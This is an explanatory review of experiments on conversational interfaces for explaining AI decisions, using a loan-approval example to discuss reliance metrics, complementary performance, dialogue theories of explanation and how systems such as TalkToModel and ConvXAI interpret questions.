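# Conversational explanations of AI decisions: what experiments show about human-AI collaboration

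## What is a conversational explanation interface, and what would count as better collaboration?

A conversational explanation interface is a chat in which a person asks for explanations of an AI model's decisions over several turns. Some accept typed questions and others offer buttons. The answers draw on explainable AI (XAI), a set of methods that give people information about why a model produced a given output or how it behaves in general. Researchers have built these interfaces for lending, healthcare and other fields where a model gives advice and a person makes the final decision. They hope people will use the advice more wisely if they can question it as well as read it. Testing this requires a definition of "more wisely", and the same behaviour can count as better under one obvious definition and worse under another.

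### One rejected loan, three screens

Suppose a loan officer receives an application with eleven features, including a decent income, a loan that is large for that income, and no credit history. A model takes the same eleven features and outputs "not credit worthy", but the officer still has to decide whether to approve the loan.

Without an explanation, she sees only the profile and the model's decision. She can agree with the rejection or overrule it, but she cannot tell whether the missing credit history or the size of the loan caused it.

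An explanation dashboard is a point-and-click screen that offers several explanation methods side by side or in tabs. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built one for a loan task, with a navigation bar that opens five methods one at a time. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it raised or lowered this one prediction. The most common attribution method, SHAP, might show a long bar for the missing credit history, pointing towards rejection, and a short bar for income, pointing the other way. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction, which might be a loan a fifth smaller. A what-if query lets the officer enter a different profile, such as the same applicant with a credit history, and get a new prediction. A global feature plot shows how the model's output varies across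 applicants in general as one feature, such as income, goes up or down. The fifth method shows the path through a decision tree, which is the sequence of splits that ends in the rejection.

He and colleagues compared this dashboard with a chat that contains the same five methods. The user clicks a button to pick a topic (the advice itself, the advice for a changed profile, or the general influence of one feature), picks a question under that topic, reads the answer and can then ask another. In another version, a language model takes typed questions, selects the method and puts the result into sentences. Our officer might first ask why the model rejected the applicant and see credit history at the top of the chart. She might then ask what the model would predict if the applicant had a credit history, and then how much credit history matters across applicants. The dashboard has these answers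 too, but she would need to know which tab to open.

Researchers usually compare chat with a dashboard because both can present the same content. If they compared chat with advice alone, any gain might come from the explanations rather than the conversation. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) notes that an earlier study lacked the dashboard comparison. In that study, 30 healthcare professionals reported that conversation gave them a clearer understanding of a model's assessments, but there was no dashboard using the same explanation methods, so the results cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the explanations.

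Dashboards also have advantages over chatbots. Participants in *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) often found the dashboard more work, but they could see the underlying values and how these related to each other, and some trusted their own answers more because of the effort they had made. The chatbot was quick and direct, but when participants doubted an answer, they lost some of the time they had saved by checking it.

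### From a question to a better decision

The case for chat is a chain of steps, and it can break at any of them.

The officer must first know what she needs to find out and be able to ask it. Chat plausibly helps with this because she can ask in something closer to her own words. A dashboard requires users to match their question to the right view, as *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* notes, and people without training in machine learning often stop asking questions and just look at what is on the screen. Still, an empty text box is not much help to someone who has no idea what to ask, which is one reason to offer buttons or suggested questions.

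The interface then has to return an explanation that answers the user's question. If she asks whether a smaller loan would have passed, an accurate chart of feature attributions doesn't answer her. It may show that the loan amount counted against the applicant, but not how much smaller the loan would have to be.

The officer has to use the answers to build a truer picture of the model, for instance that a missing credit history nearly decides the outcome while income barely affects it. He and colleagues expected conversation to help with this because no single explanation method gives the whole picture, and a two-way exchange might keep people engaged long enough to combine several. The danger is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) raises the possibility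 that the fluency of language models strengthens this illusion while understanding gets worse. An officer who feels well informed may then be less inclined to look for the model's mistakes.

Next, she has to use the picture selectively. Perhaps this applicant has no credit history because he has just moved to the country, and the officer knows that he made regular repayments abroad for years, which none of the eleven features record. If she has learned how heavily the model relies on credit history, she has reason to overrule it here and to accept its advice on the next file. This is usually called appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition, which is that people agree with the AI's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

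Even selective following may not improve decisions much. For the officer to add anything, she must be right in some cases where the model is wrong, and there must be some sign of its errors that she could detect. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If every error were random, questioning the AI would not help, and the best policy would be to always follow it if it is better than the officer on average and never follow it if it is worse.

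So each link needs its own test. A questionnaire about whether people enjoyed the chat tests none of them, and a quiz on how well people understand the model doesn't test whether they will overrule it when they should. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* treats understanding the model, spotting its errors and accuracy on the task as separate outcomes. Selective following is the hardest link to measure, because a person's final answer does not show how they reached it.

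### Deciding twice

If the officer rejects the loan, as the AI advised, she may have been persuaded or she may have meant to reject it from the start. The standard way to tell is to have her judge the application alone, then show her the AI's advice (with or without explanations) and let her confirm or change her decision. Psychologists developed this design to study how people take advice from other people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a design with two or more stages. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same design to advice from language models.

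Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can affect how they respond to it. Someone who has already worked through a case may stick to her first answer, or may be better prepared to notice bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that such anchoring could explain why their participants switched so rarely. Many real decisions also have no unaided first stage. An officer, for example, sees the score as soon as she opens the file. Results from two-stage experiments therefore only approximate what she would do at work, and may well understate over-reliance there.

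What the design buys is a record of who was right at each stage, from which researchers compute four fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes them out together:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions.
- Switch fraction = decisions that the person changed to match the AI ÷ decisions on which the person and the AI first differed.
- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right.
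- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Agreement and switching show how much people follow the AI, whether or not they should. Schemmer and colleagues' measures, RAIR and RSR, split disagreements by who was right. They leave out cases where the person's first decision matches the AI's advice. If the officer rejects a loan, the AI recommends rejection, and she rejects it again, nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on.

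### Ten loan decisions

Let the officer decide ten applications with the help of an AI that is right on seven. On her own she is right on four of those seven and on two of the other three, so six in all. The ten cases then fall into four groups:

- In four cases both are right.
- In three cases she is wrong and the AI could correct her.
- In two cases the AI is wrong and she could correct it.
- In one case both are wrong.

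Suppose she switches to the AI's answer in two of the three cases where it could correct her, and keeps her own answer in one of the two where she could correct it. Her RAIR is 2/3 and her RSR is 1/2, and she finishes with 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 right. An officer who always follows the AI gains all three corrections but loses both of her own correct answers. Her RAIR is 1 and her RSR is 0, and she also finishes with seven right. Perfect selection would give 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The tenth case stays wrong because neither she nor the AI has the right answer.

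| How the officer treats the advice | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR | Right out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Selects, with some mistakes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Follows it every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Selects perfectly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Accuracy alone cannot reveal blind following, because the officer who thinks about each case and the one who clicks "accept" ten times get the same score. Agreement and switching identify the officer who always accepts, but each has the same value for the officer who makes mistakes in selecting and the one who makes none. Only RAIR and RSR together separate all four rows. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also combines the two sides into one ratio, the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. The ratio is 0.67 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.3, for the officer who selects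 with some mistakes, and exactly 1 for the officer who always accepts, since that officer follows wrong advice at the same rate as correct advice.

Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. They show that an older way of counting, still used in about half the papers they reviewed, treats a case as over-reliance whenever the final decision is wrong and matches wrong advice, even if the first decision was also wrong. By that count, the officer with some mistakes accepted wrong advice in two of three cases. The stricter count includes only cases where her first decision was right, and by that count she accepted wrong advice in one of two. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

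These figures are also fractions of very few cases. The example uses the same format as He and colleagues' loan experiment, ten decisions with an AI that is right on seven, and only five of the ten provide evidence about reliance. A participant's RSR can depend on just two decisions, in which case one more lapse lowers it from 0.5 to 0. Such figures are therefore meaningful only as averages over many people.

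### Gains from following more

The trap in the table is a practical one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens to people who cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. If such a person follows a share A of the recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time, her expected accuracy is

0.7 × A + 0.3 × (1 − A) = 0.3 + 0.4 × A.

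The first term is the share of decisions in which she follows a correct recommendation, and the second is the share in which she happens to reject a wrong one. Accuracy rises linearly with A. She gets 50% of her decisions right at A = 50% and 66% at A = 90%, even though her judgement has not improved. An interface that only made people more compliant would therefore appear successful in any experiment that measured accuracy alone, as long as the AI was better than chance.

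In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, counted over all trials, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as a sign that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

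However, compliance can raise the score only to the AI's own 70%, which the formula gives when A is 100%. This is the reason to ask for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the ten loan decisions, the pair must get at least eight right, since the officer alone gets six and the AI alone gets seven.

Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for clearing it. Start from the AI's score. The person adds a correct decision each time she holds firm against wrong advice, and loses one each time she refuses a correction that she needed. Provided that she leaves alone the cases in which the two of them already agreed, the team beats the AI only if

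RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA,

where IA is the number of cases in which she was first right and the AI wrong, and CA the number in which she was first wrong and the AI right. For the officer who selects with some mistakes, the left side is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the right side is 0.33 × 3 = 1. It is an exact tie: she rescues one loan decision and spoils another. One more good call on either side would take the pair to eight. For the officer who always accepts, both sides are zero, and they stay at zero however many decisions she makes.

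### What explanations have achieved without conversation

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, a form of feature attribution. With the highlighted words, RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, a borderline significant result. RSR fell from about 72% to 69%, which could easily be noise. The researchers interpret this as a real but partial benefit, because people accepted more of the corrections they needed without a clear rise in the acceptance of wrong advice. That seems fair, though a small rise is still possible. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy after advice, and neither showed complementary performance.

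The same experiment gives a reason to be wary of using trust to measure collaboration. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its good corrections (higher RAIR) but also gave up more of their own correct answers (lower RSR). A chat that made people feel warmer towards the model could easily have the same effects, and the higher score on a trust questionnaire would look like progress.

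The measured benefit of explanations also depends heavily on the comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments on classification tasks from nine articles. People with explained AI advice did clearly better than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. Compared with people who had the advice without an explanation, they gained only 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so there may be no gain at all. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. Results varied widely between studies in both comparisons, and some studies found that explanations made performance worse. *In Search of Verifiability* finds a similar pattern in the literature, where explanations rarely lead to complementary performance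 and have harmed appropriate reliance in many studies.

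## Who proposed conversation as the way to explain AI decisions, and why?

People were questioning expert systems about their advice long before language models existed. Computer scientists built these programs from the 1970s onwards by writing down a specialist's knowledge as rules. When a user asked why the program had reached a conclusion, it usually answered with the chain of inferences that led to the conclusion, which *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004) calls a trace explanation. A trace is easy to produce because the program has already made the inferences, but it may not make the conclusion clear to a user who lacks the expertise behind the rules.

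Walton describes two kinds of explanation that go further. A strategic explanation shows how a step fits into the program's plan for solving the problem. A deep explanation takes account of what the user knows and doesn't know, so the program needs some picture of the user, and the user's questions are an obvious source. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention an early attempt, Alison Cawsey's 1993 EDGE system, which adapted to the user's knowledge during the interaction. They think the field has made limited progress since.

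### Talking to a junior colleague

In the early 1990s, three computer scientists in Liverpool objected to the way expert systems dealt with their users. In *A Dialogue Game for Dialectical Interaction with Expert Systems*, Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng criticized the consultation style of MYCIN, an early medical system, in which the user supplies the facts of the case and the program gives advice. They argued that this style was wrong for medicine and law, where a person has to answer for the decision and the user often knows more than the program about parts of the problem. They wanted a session to feel like a discussion with a colleague, perhaps a junior one, who offers insight and criticism and helps the user to think aloud.

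Their example is about sterilising surgical instruments. A questioner asks whether boiling water will kill a certain germ. The expert says no, because the germ dies only at 103°C and water boils at 100°C. The questioner objects that this water comes from Portsmouth, where the chalk supposedly raises the boiling point to 104°C. The questioner, who knows less about germs, can correct the expert only because the expert gave reasons one at a time and let the questioner challenge them.

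The loan officer who knows about an applicant's repayments abroad is in the questioner's position. The chat in He and colleagues' loan experiment would help her only partly, because it explains a fixed model. She could change any of the eleven features and see a new prediction, but she could not add a new one. Bench-Capon and colleagues wanted the user to be able to extend and modify the program's rules through the conversation. They also warned that restating a program's output in natural language would not be enough, because a discussion needs rules for making a case, challenging it and withdrawing a claim. Their dialogue game has six kinds of move, and they sketched how a program might play it.

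### Explaining, then checking

Walton, a philosopher of argument, made conversation part of the definition of explanation. In his account, an explanation succeeds when it transfers understanding from one party in a dialogue to another. The questioner asks about something they only partly understand, and the explainer, who shares enough background to see what is missing, supplies it. In Walton's everyday example, a woman shows a new colleague how the office photocopier works. He already knows roughly how such machines work, so she explains only the peculiarities of this one.

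An explanation in this sense differs from an argument in its purpose. According to Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, an argument is meant to convince someone of a claim that is in doubt, while an explanation is meant to help someone understand something already accepted as true. The same words, such as "Because he has no credit history", can be used for either purpose, and the question that prompted them could be a request for either.

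The distinction matters for AI advice. When the officer asks why the applicant is not credit worthy, she may accept that the model produced that output and want to know why it did. Or she may want to know whether the applicant really is a bad risk, which is what she has to decide. Feature attribution answers only the first question. If she takes that answer as settling the second, she has treated an explanation of the model as an argument for its advice, and she may follow the advice when it is wrong. Bex and Walton hold that only the context of the dialogue can distinguish an explanation from an argument. In a chat she can make clear which question she meant, but the chat won't protect her if she hasn't noticed the difference herself.

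Walton also warns that people's confidence in their own understanding is often misleading, and that explanations which feel right are often associated with bias. A few years later, in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, Walton (2011) proposed a remedy. The explanation dialogue has an opening, an explanation and a closing stage, and then shifts to a separate "examination dialogue" that tests whether the questioner has understood. The loan officer, for example, might be given a new application and asked to predict the model's decision. If she predicts approval because the applicant's income is high, and the model rejects him for lack of a credit history, the explanation has failed, even if she felt satisfied with it. This test directly addresses the illusion of explanatory depth, but the later proposals mostly leave it out.

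### How people explain things to each other

Arioua and Croitoru formalized and extended Walton's system in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, but the idea reached the wider AI field through work from social science. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He criticized AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, because the people who build a model are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He drew four findings from the survey.

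Miller's first finding is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they often leave the other thing unsaid. Walton's example was "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which changes meaning with the stress: why Adam and not somebody else, why the apple and not some other food, or why he ate it instead of doing something else with it. The second finding is that people are selective. They hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event, and they choose one or two causes from a great many, with some bias. The third is that causes make more effective explanations than statistical relationships do. The fourth is that explanation is social. One person transfers knowledge to another in a conversation or other interaction, and the explainer shapes it to fit what they think the other person already believes.

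A SHAP chart fits the first two findings poorly. It scores all eleven features when the officer probably wants one or two. It also doesn't show the comparison she has in mind, which she could specify in a conversation. For example, she may be comparing this applicant with one from last week who had the same income and got the loan.

That is a good reason to let people ask follow-up questions, but a weaker reason to expect chat to improve their decisions. Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Applying it to machines depends on the claim that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect human kinds of explanation from them. Even if that is true, an explanation can meet people's expectations without helping them spot a bad recommendation. Explanations can also be "social" without typed sentences. Madumal and colleagues, including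 Miller, say explicitly that the questions and answers could take place through visualisations. By that standard, a dashboard with a what-if query already offers some interaction.

### What 398 recorded dialogues look like

Madumal and colleagues thought that Walton's models were idealised and that most work of this kind lacked empirical validation. They therefore collected transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, supreme court hearings, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each passage by hand as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation, an acknowledgement or a counter-argument, then grouped the labels and worked out which ones follow which.

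In the loan case, the resulting protocol begins when the officer asks a question or the system offers an explanation unprompted. If she asks a question, the system either explains or asks what she means. She can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up or dispute it. If she disputes it, the two argue the point within the explanation, then return to where they were. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

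Madumal and colleagues did not derive an examination stage like Walton's from the transcripts. People indicated that they had understood, and the conversation moved on. Most types of dialogue were most likely to end with an explanation and no reply. This is informative about how people talk, but an AI adviser that copies natural conversation will also copy the habit of accepting "I see" without checking that the person understood. That may do little harm among colleagues who will notice a misunderstanding later, but the loan officer has to make her decision as soon as the chat ends.

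The transcripts also give some reason to doubt that people talk to machines as they talk to each other. Argument was common in most of the human conversations but rare in those with chatbots. The chatbots of the time may have been bad at arguing. Still, the difference matters because good collaboration depends most on the officer's willingness to argue with the system.

To test the protocol, the researchers had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a board game about building railway routes, on a computer against a human opponent. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans from the opponent's moves and eye movements, and the players could question it in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's replies, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, people made several conversational moves at once, for instance by starting to argue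 before they had an answer to their last question.

The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because half of each conversation was almost certain to fit the protocol. The hidden researcher followed it on purpose, and ended the dialogue if a player made a move it didn't allow. The test suggests only that players mostly stayed within the permitted moves when the researcher did. Madumal and colleagues analysed the sequence of moves, but did not report whether players understood the agent's predictions better or won more games.

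### The disappointing record of one-off explanations

While theorists argued for dialogue, experiments gave practitioners a practical reason to want something new. The meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding explanations to AI advice, though it had little evidence to pool. A search up to February 2022 found 393 articles, of which 33 met the criteria. The researchers then kept only the classification experiments that reported accuracy, gave complete figures and assigned different people to different conditions, which left nine articles. These provided eleven comparisons between advice with and without an explanation, covering 999 observations.

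The variation between studies matters more than the tiny average gain. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a further study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations, so a designer could not tell in advance whether an explanation might do noticeable harm or a fair amount of good. They also found that AI support helped people more on text than on tabular data, the kind of data in a loan application.

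The explanations in those eleven comparisons included decision rules, examples, highlighted words and confidence scores, but none was a conversation. So the result is a reason to try other kinds of explanation, and conversation was one of several candidates.

He and colleagues argue for conversation because any single explanation method has limits, and because people who use AI systems differ in expertise and want to know different things, so a fixed explanation will suit few of them. They also borrow a standard for good explanations from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and others, which a conversation could in principle meet: an explanation should help people form a coherent picture of the model, be complete enough to prevent misunderstanding, and be interactive, so that people can resolve contradictions.

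A chat should help if explanations failed because they didn't match what people wanted to know. But they may have failed because people could not recognise the model's errors even with the right information in front of them, in which case a chat that returns the same SHAP scores will fail too. He and colleagues also list higher trust as a known advantage of conversational interfaces, although in the hotel-review experiment the more trusting participants gave up more of their own correct answers.

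### Twenty-six practitioners who wanted to talk to their models

The most direct evidence of demand for conversational explanations comes from *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), which reports 30-minute interviews with 26 practitioners. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanation methods on models that diagnose diseases, from diabetes to rare cancers. The other twelve were policy researchers who used them on models for financial decisions such as loan approval. All had worked with SHAP or similar methods for at least six months, and 16 had done so for more than a year. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, another common attribution method, but nobody understood the inner workings of any other method.

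All 26 participants liked that their existing tools gave them some insight into deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing the direction of each feature's effect on a prediction. They typically looked at the top five to eight features. But 25 disliked being unable to have a conversation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Twenty-four also complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was, and 21 wanted better explanations for subgroups of cases, such as all patients over 65.

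Asked what a dialogue system should offer, they agreed most widely on these points:

- It should remove the need to learn and write commands to get an explanation (24 of 26).
- It should state how accurate each explanation is (24).
- It should remember the context and allow follow-up questions (23).
- It should answer in real time (21).
- It should choose the explanation method itself, so that users need not ask for one by name (17).

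Many of them imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask to explain a decision. Bench-Capon et al. had made the same comparison about thirty years earlier, though in their version the colleague could also be corrected.

Lakkaraju and colleagues drew five design principles from the interviews. A system should interact appropriately, understanding an ongoing series of requests and matching each to a suitable explanation. It should respond appropriately, with informative answers put in context. Its responses should be calibrated, with a reliable indication of how much to trust each explanation. It should reduce the work of getting explanations, especially the need to write code. And it should consider context, including earlier questions, answers and data.

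These principles are sensible, but none requires the system to find out whether the user has understood, so Walton's examination stage is missing here too. Lakkaraju and colleagues want people to trust a model more when it is right for the right reasons and less when it isn't, but they rely on good answers and stated confidence to achieve this.

### How far the interviews go

The paper reports in one place that 24 of the 26 interviewees wanted some form of interactive dialogue, and elsewhere that 25 did. Probably 24 raised the idea unprompted and one of the other two agreed when the interviewers asked. The paper also counts the answers behind the list of wishes out of 26, although the interviewers put that question to only 25 people. Neither discrepancy changes the finding that almost all of the interviewees wanted dialogue.

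Nobody in the study used a working dialogue system, so the participants were supporting one they had imagined. One said, "I can't wait for that day." People tend to imagine a system that works, so they would not have pictured it misreading a question or giving a fluent wrong answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that language models can give incorrect replies and lose track of the context, and that scripted replies are more dependable but may be too rigid for a real conversation.

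The interviewers also offered a narrow choice. They asked participants who hadn't brought up dialogue themselves whether they would prefer a single explanation or an interactive dialogue. They didn't offer a dashboard, which could meet several of the complaints. A dashboard can show subgroups and let users try out changes to a case, without requiring them to write code. Some of the 25 may have wanted any kind of interaction and chosen dialogue because it was the only interactive option offered.

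Practitioners also want to know how accurate an explanation is. This wish ties for first place among theirs, but no interface can provide that information by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that existing explanation methods can give quite different results after a slight change to a case, or even when they are simply run again, and that few measures of their quality exist. They expect these faults to carry over into a dialogue. A chat that stated an unstable attribution confidently would leave these practitioners worse off than the raw chart, because it would show even less of the doubt.

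All 26 interviewees were also experienced users of explanation tools, and their frustration came from knowing what they wanted to ask next. A loan officer who has never seen a SHAP chart may not know what to ask. The interviews are good evidence that trained users find one-off explanations confining, but because they were about preferences, they couldn't measure whether conversation would change what anyone understands or decides.

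### The four works behind the current proposal

When He and colleagues describe conversational explanation as a promising direction for human-AI collaboration, they cite four works, which differ a good deal in kind:

- Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) offer an argument, supported by the interviews and an outline design.
- *TalkToModel* (2022), by Dylan Slack and others, is a working system that answers questions about a machine learning model in natural language.
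- *ConvXAI* (2023), by Hua Shen and others, is also a system, and it gives writers of scientific papers several kinds of AI explanation through a chat.
- Sumit Srivastava, Mariët Theune and Alejandro Catala (2023) ran an experiment on lexical alignment, in which a conversational agent picks up the user's own words, and on whether it helps people to understand explanations.

Slack, Lakkaraju and Sameer Singh co-wrote the first two works, so the four works represent three research groups. Elsewhere in the same paper, He and colleagues list five studies that combine conversation with explanation methods, leaving out Srivastava's and adding two others. They report that no existing work had systematically examined how a conversational explanation interface affects people's trust in an AI system or their ability to rely on it appropriately.

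## How does a chat interface turn a question into an explanation?

ConvXAI and TalkToModel, the two working systems that He and colleagues cite, process a typed question quite differently. Suppose the loan officer asks, "Why did the model refuse this applicant, and what if her income were higher?" The question contains two requests, one for feature attribution ("why") and one for a new prediction on a changed profile ("what if"). "Her" has to be matched to a row in the data, and "higher" has to be replaced with a number, which the officer hasn't given. Someone or something has to work out these details before an explanation method can run, and the designs differ mainly in who or what does so.

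### Buttons

In the simplest design, a loan officer chooses her question by clicking a button, as in the chat from He and colleagues' loan experiment. She clicks "why this decision" to get a chart or a fixed sentence, then "what if" to enter a new income. This is much like using a dashboard whose tabs are labelled with questions. Because she doesn't phrase the question herself, the software can't misinterpret her words.

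When an interface offers explanations through buttons, the usual problem is that users can't find the right button or that there isn't one. *ConvXAI* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of a system that explains automated feedback on the abstracts of scientific papers. It had buttons for eight kinds of explanation, though people could also type questions, and a researcher played the chatbot. The seven testers liked having several methods available, but the number of options often overwhelmed them, and one wanted to see the big picture before any details. All seven worked or studied in AI or a neighbouring field, and someone outside it, such as a loan officer, would probably find eight buttons no easier.

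### Sorting questions into types

The finished ConvXAI has an intent classifier, a program that assigns each question to one of eleven fixed types. Shen and colleagues built it by combining hand-written rules with a small trained language model. Ten of the types each lead to one explanation method, and the eleventh is "others". The system runs the chosen method and puts the result into a sentence template, sometimes with a picture. It also keeps a record of earlier questions and settings, so a writer who has just seen three similar sentences from published papers can type "2 + background" and get two that serve as background.

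In a loan version, the system would reduce the officer's sentence to a single label, perhaps "feature attribution", and might reply, "The features that counted most towards refusal were credit history and loan amount." Because the label covers only one request, the officer would have to ask about income separately. Two participants praised ConvXAI for coping with their typing errors, which one of them attributed to its picking out keywords. But keywords don't always show what someone wants to know. "Why did the model refuse her?" and "Why did the model refuse her when it accepted the last applicant?" share most of their keywords, although the second asks for a comparison.

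*XAgent*, a 2024 prototype by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, applies the same approach to German loan data. They started from a published bank of questions people ask about AI systems and generated many paraphrases of each. A classifier matches the user's question to the closest one in the bank and estimates the probability that the match is right. If that probability is too low, XAgent lists the five most similar questions and lets the user pick one or rephrase, whereas the previous version did not answer and the conversation stopped. If someone asks how "this feature" affects the prediction without naming it, XAgent asks which feature.

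When XAgent can't confidently interpret a question, it shows the user a menu. This is a fairly safe way to fail, but it happens with very ordinary questions. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which XAgent tells a user that they will not get the loan. The user types "Why?", and XAgent replies with an apology for not being sure what the question means, followed by a menu.

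### Translating the question into a query

TalkToModel replaces the single label with a short program. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, defined a small query language with operations such as selecting rows, changing a feature, making a prediction and explaining one. A language model translates the user's sentence into this language, the system runs the query, and templates turn the results into text. In simplified form, the officer's question might become:

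- select applicant 38 → explain the prediction
- select applicant 38 → raise income by 500 → predict

Operations can be combined, so one query can cover both halves of her question. Operations also work on groups, so she could ask about all applicants over 30. Slack and colleagues found that the language could express 30 of 31 typical questions that other researchers had drawn from interviews with designers of AI products.

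The translator needs training for each new dataset. The system inserts the dataset's feature names into prepared question patterns, which typically gives 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of question and query, and the researchers then train a language model called T5 on the pairs. T5 writes a query one piece at a time, giving every possible next piece a probability at each step. TalkToModel sets that probability to zero for any piece that the grammar of the query language does not allow at that point, a technique known as constrained decoding. For example, where the grammar requires a feature, T5 can only write names from the dataset, so it cannot write "salary" if the column is called "income".

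Constrained decoding guarantees that the query will run, but not that it matches what the officer meant. The operation that changes a feature requires a number, and she said only "higher", so the model may well fill in an amount she never chose.

TalkToModel can also get follow-up questions wrong. It handles them with operations that fetch the last selection or action from the conversation. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a user of a diabetes model asks what the prediction would be if glucose were 50, then asks "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets body mass index to 105 and predicts diabetes. In the loan case, an officer who tried a second income figure could get an answer about a different feature. The template states which values the system changed, so a careful reader could catch the mistake.

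### Choosing which explanation to show

"Why" has another difficulty, which is that attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. TalkToModel therefore computes five attributions, one with SHAP and four with different settings of LIME, and shows the one that scores best on a test of faithfulness, unless the user asks for a particular method. The idea is that if an explanation has found the features that matter most, small random changes to those features should move the prediction a lot. For an applicant x, the score is

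Faith = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(K), where F(k) = the average of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to an outcome such as refusal, and x′ is the same applicant after random changes to the explanation's k top-ranked features. Slack and colleagues average over 10,000 random changes and set K to half the number of features, rounded down, so K would be five for the eleven features in the loan example.

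In a hypothetical example with K = 2, one explanation ranks credit history first and loan size second. Changing credit history moves the probability of refusal by 0.20 on average, and changing both moves it by 0.26, for a score of 0.46. The other explanation ranks age first and income second, and the corresponding shifts are 0.03 and 0.05, for a score of 0.08, so the officer gets the first explanation. If two scores differ by less than 0.01, the system selects the explanation whose ranking is more stable when the case changes slightly.

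This partly addresses a complaint from Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees, who couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was. But the score depends only on the order of the features, so it can't show whether the bars on the chart are the right length. The best of the five explanations may also still be a poor one.

### Letting a language model call the tools

Newer systems use tool calling, in which a general language model chooses from predefined functions and fills in their arguments. The model receives the question, the earlier conversation and a description of each function, and returns a call such as "explain the prediction for applicant 38". These systems don't need a fixed list of question types or a specially trained translator.

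Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, built such a system with 20 functions to explain forecasts of a building's electricity use. In one test case, which closely resembles the officer's question, a user who has just looked up record 38 asks what the prediction is and how to change it. The correct response is two function calls, one for the prediction and one for counterfactuals, both using the number 38 from the conversation. The researchers moved the system to a heart-disease model by rewriting the function descriptions, without new training.

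SimXAI has eleven functions and a language model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model first decides whether it needs a function. If it does, it chooses one and looks for the arguments. If an argument is missing, the model searches the earlier conversation, and if that fails, it asks the user. After the function has run, the model writes the answer. Ideally, SimXAI would respond to "what if her income were higher?" by asking how much higher.

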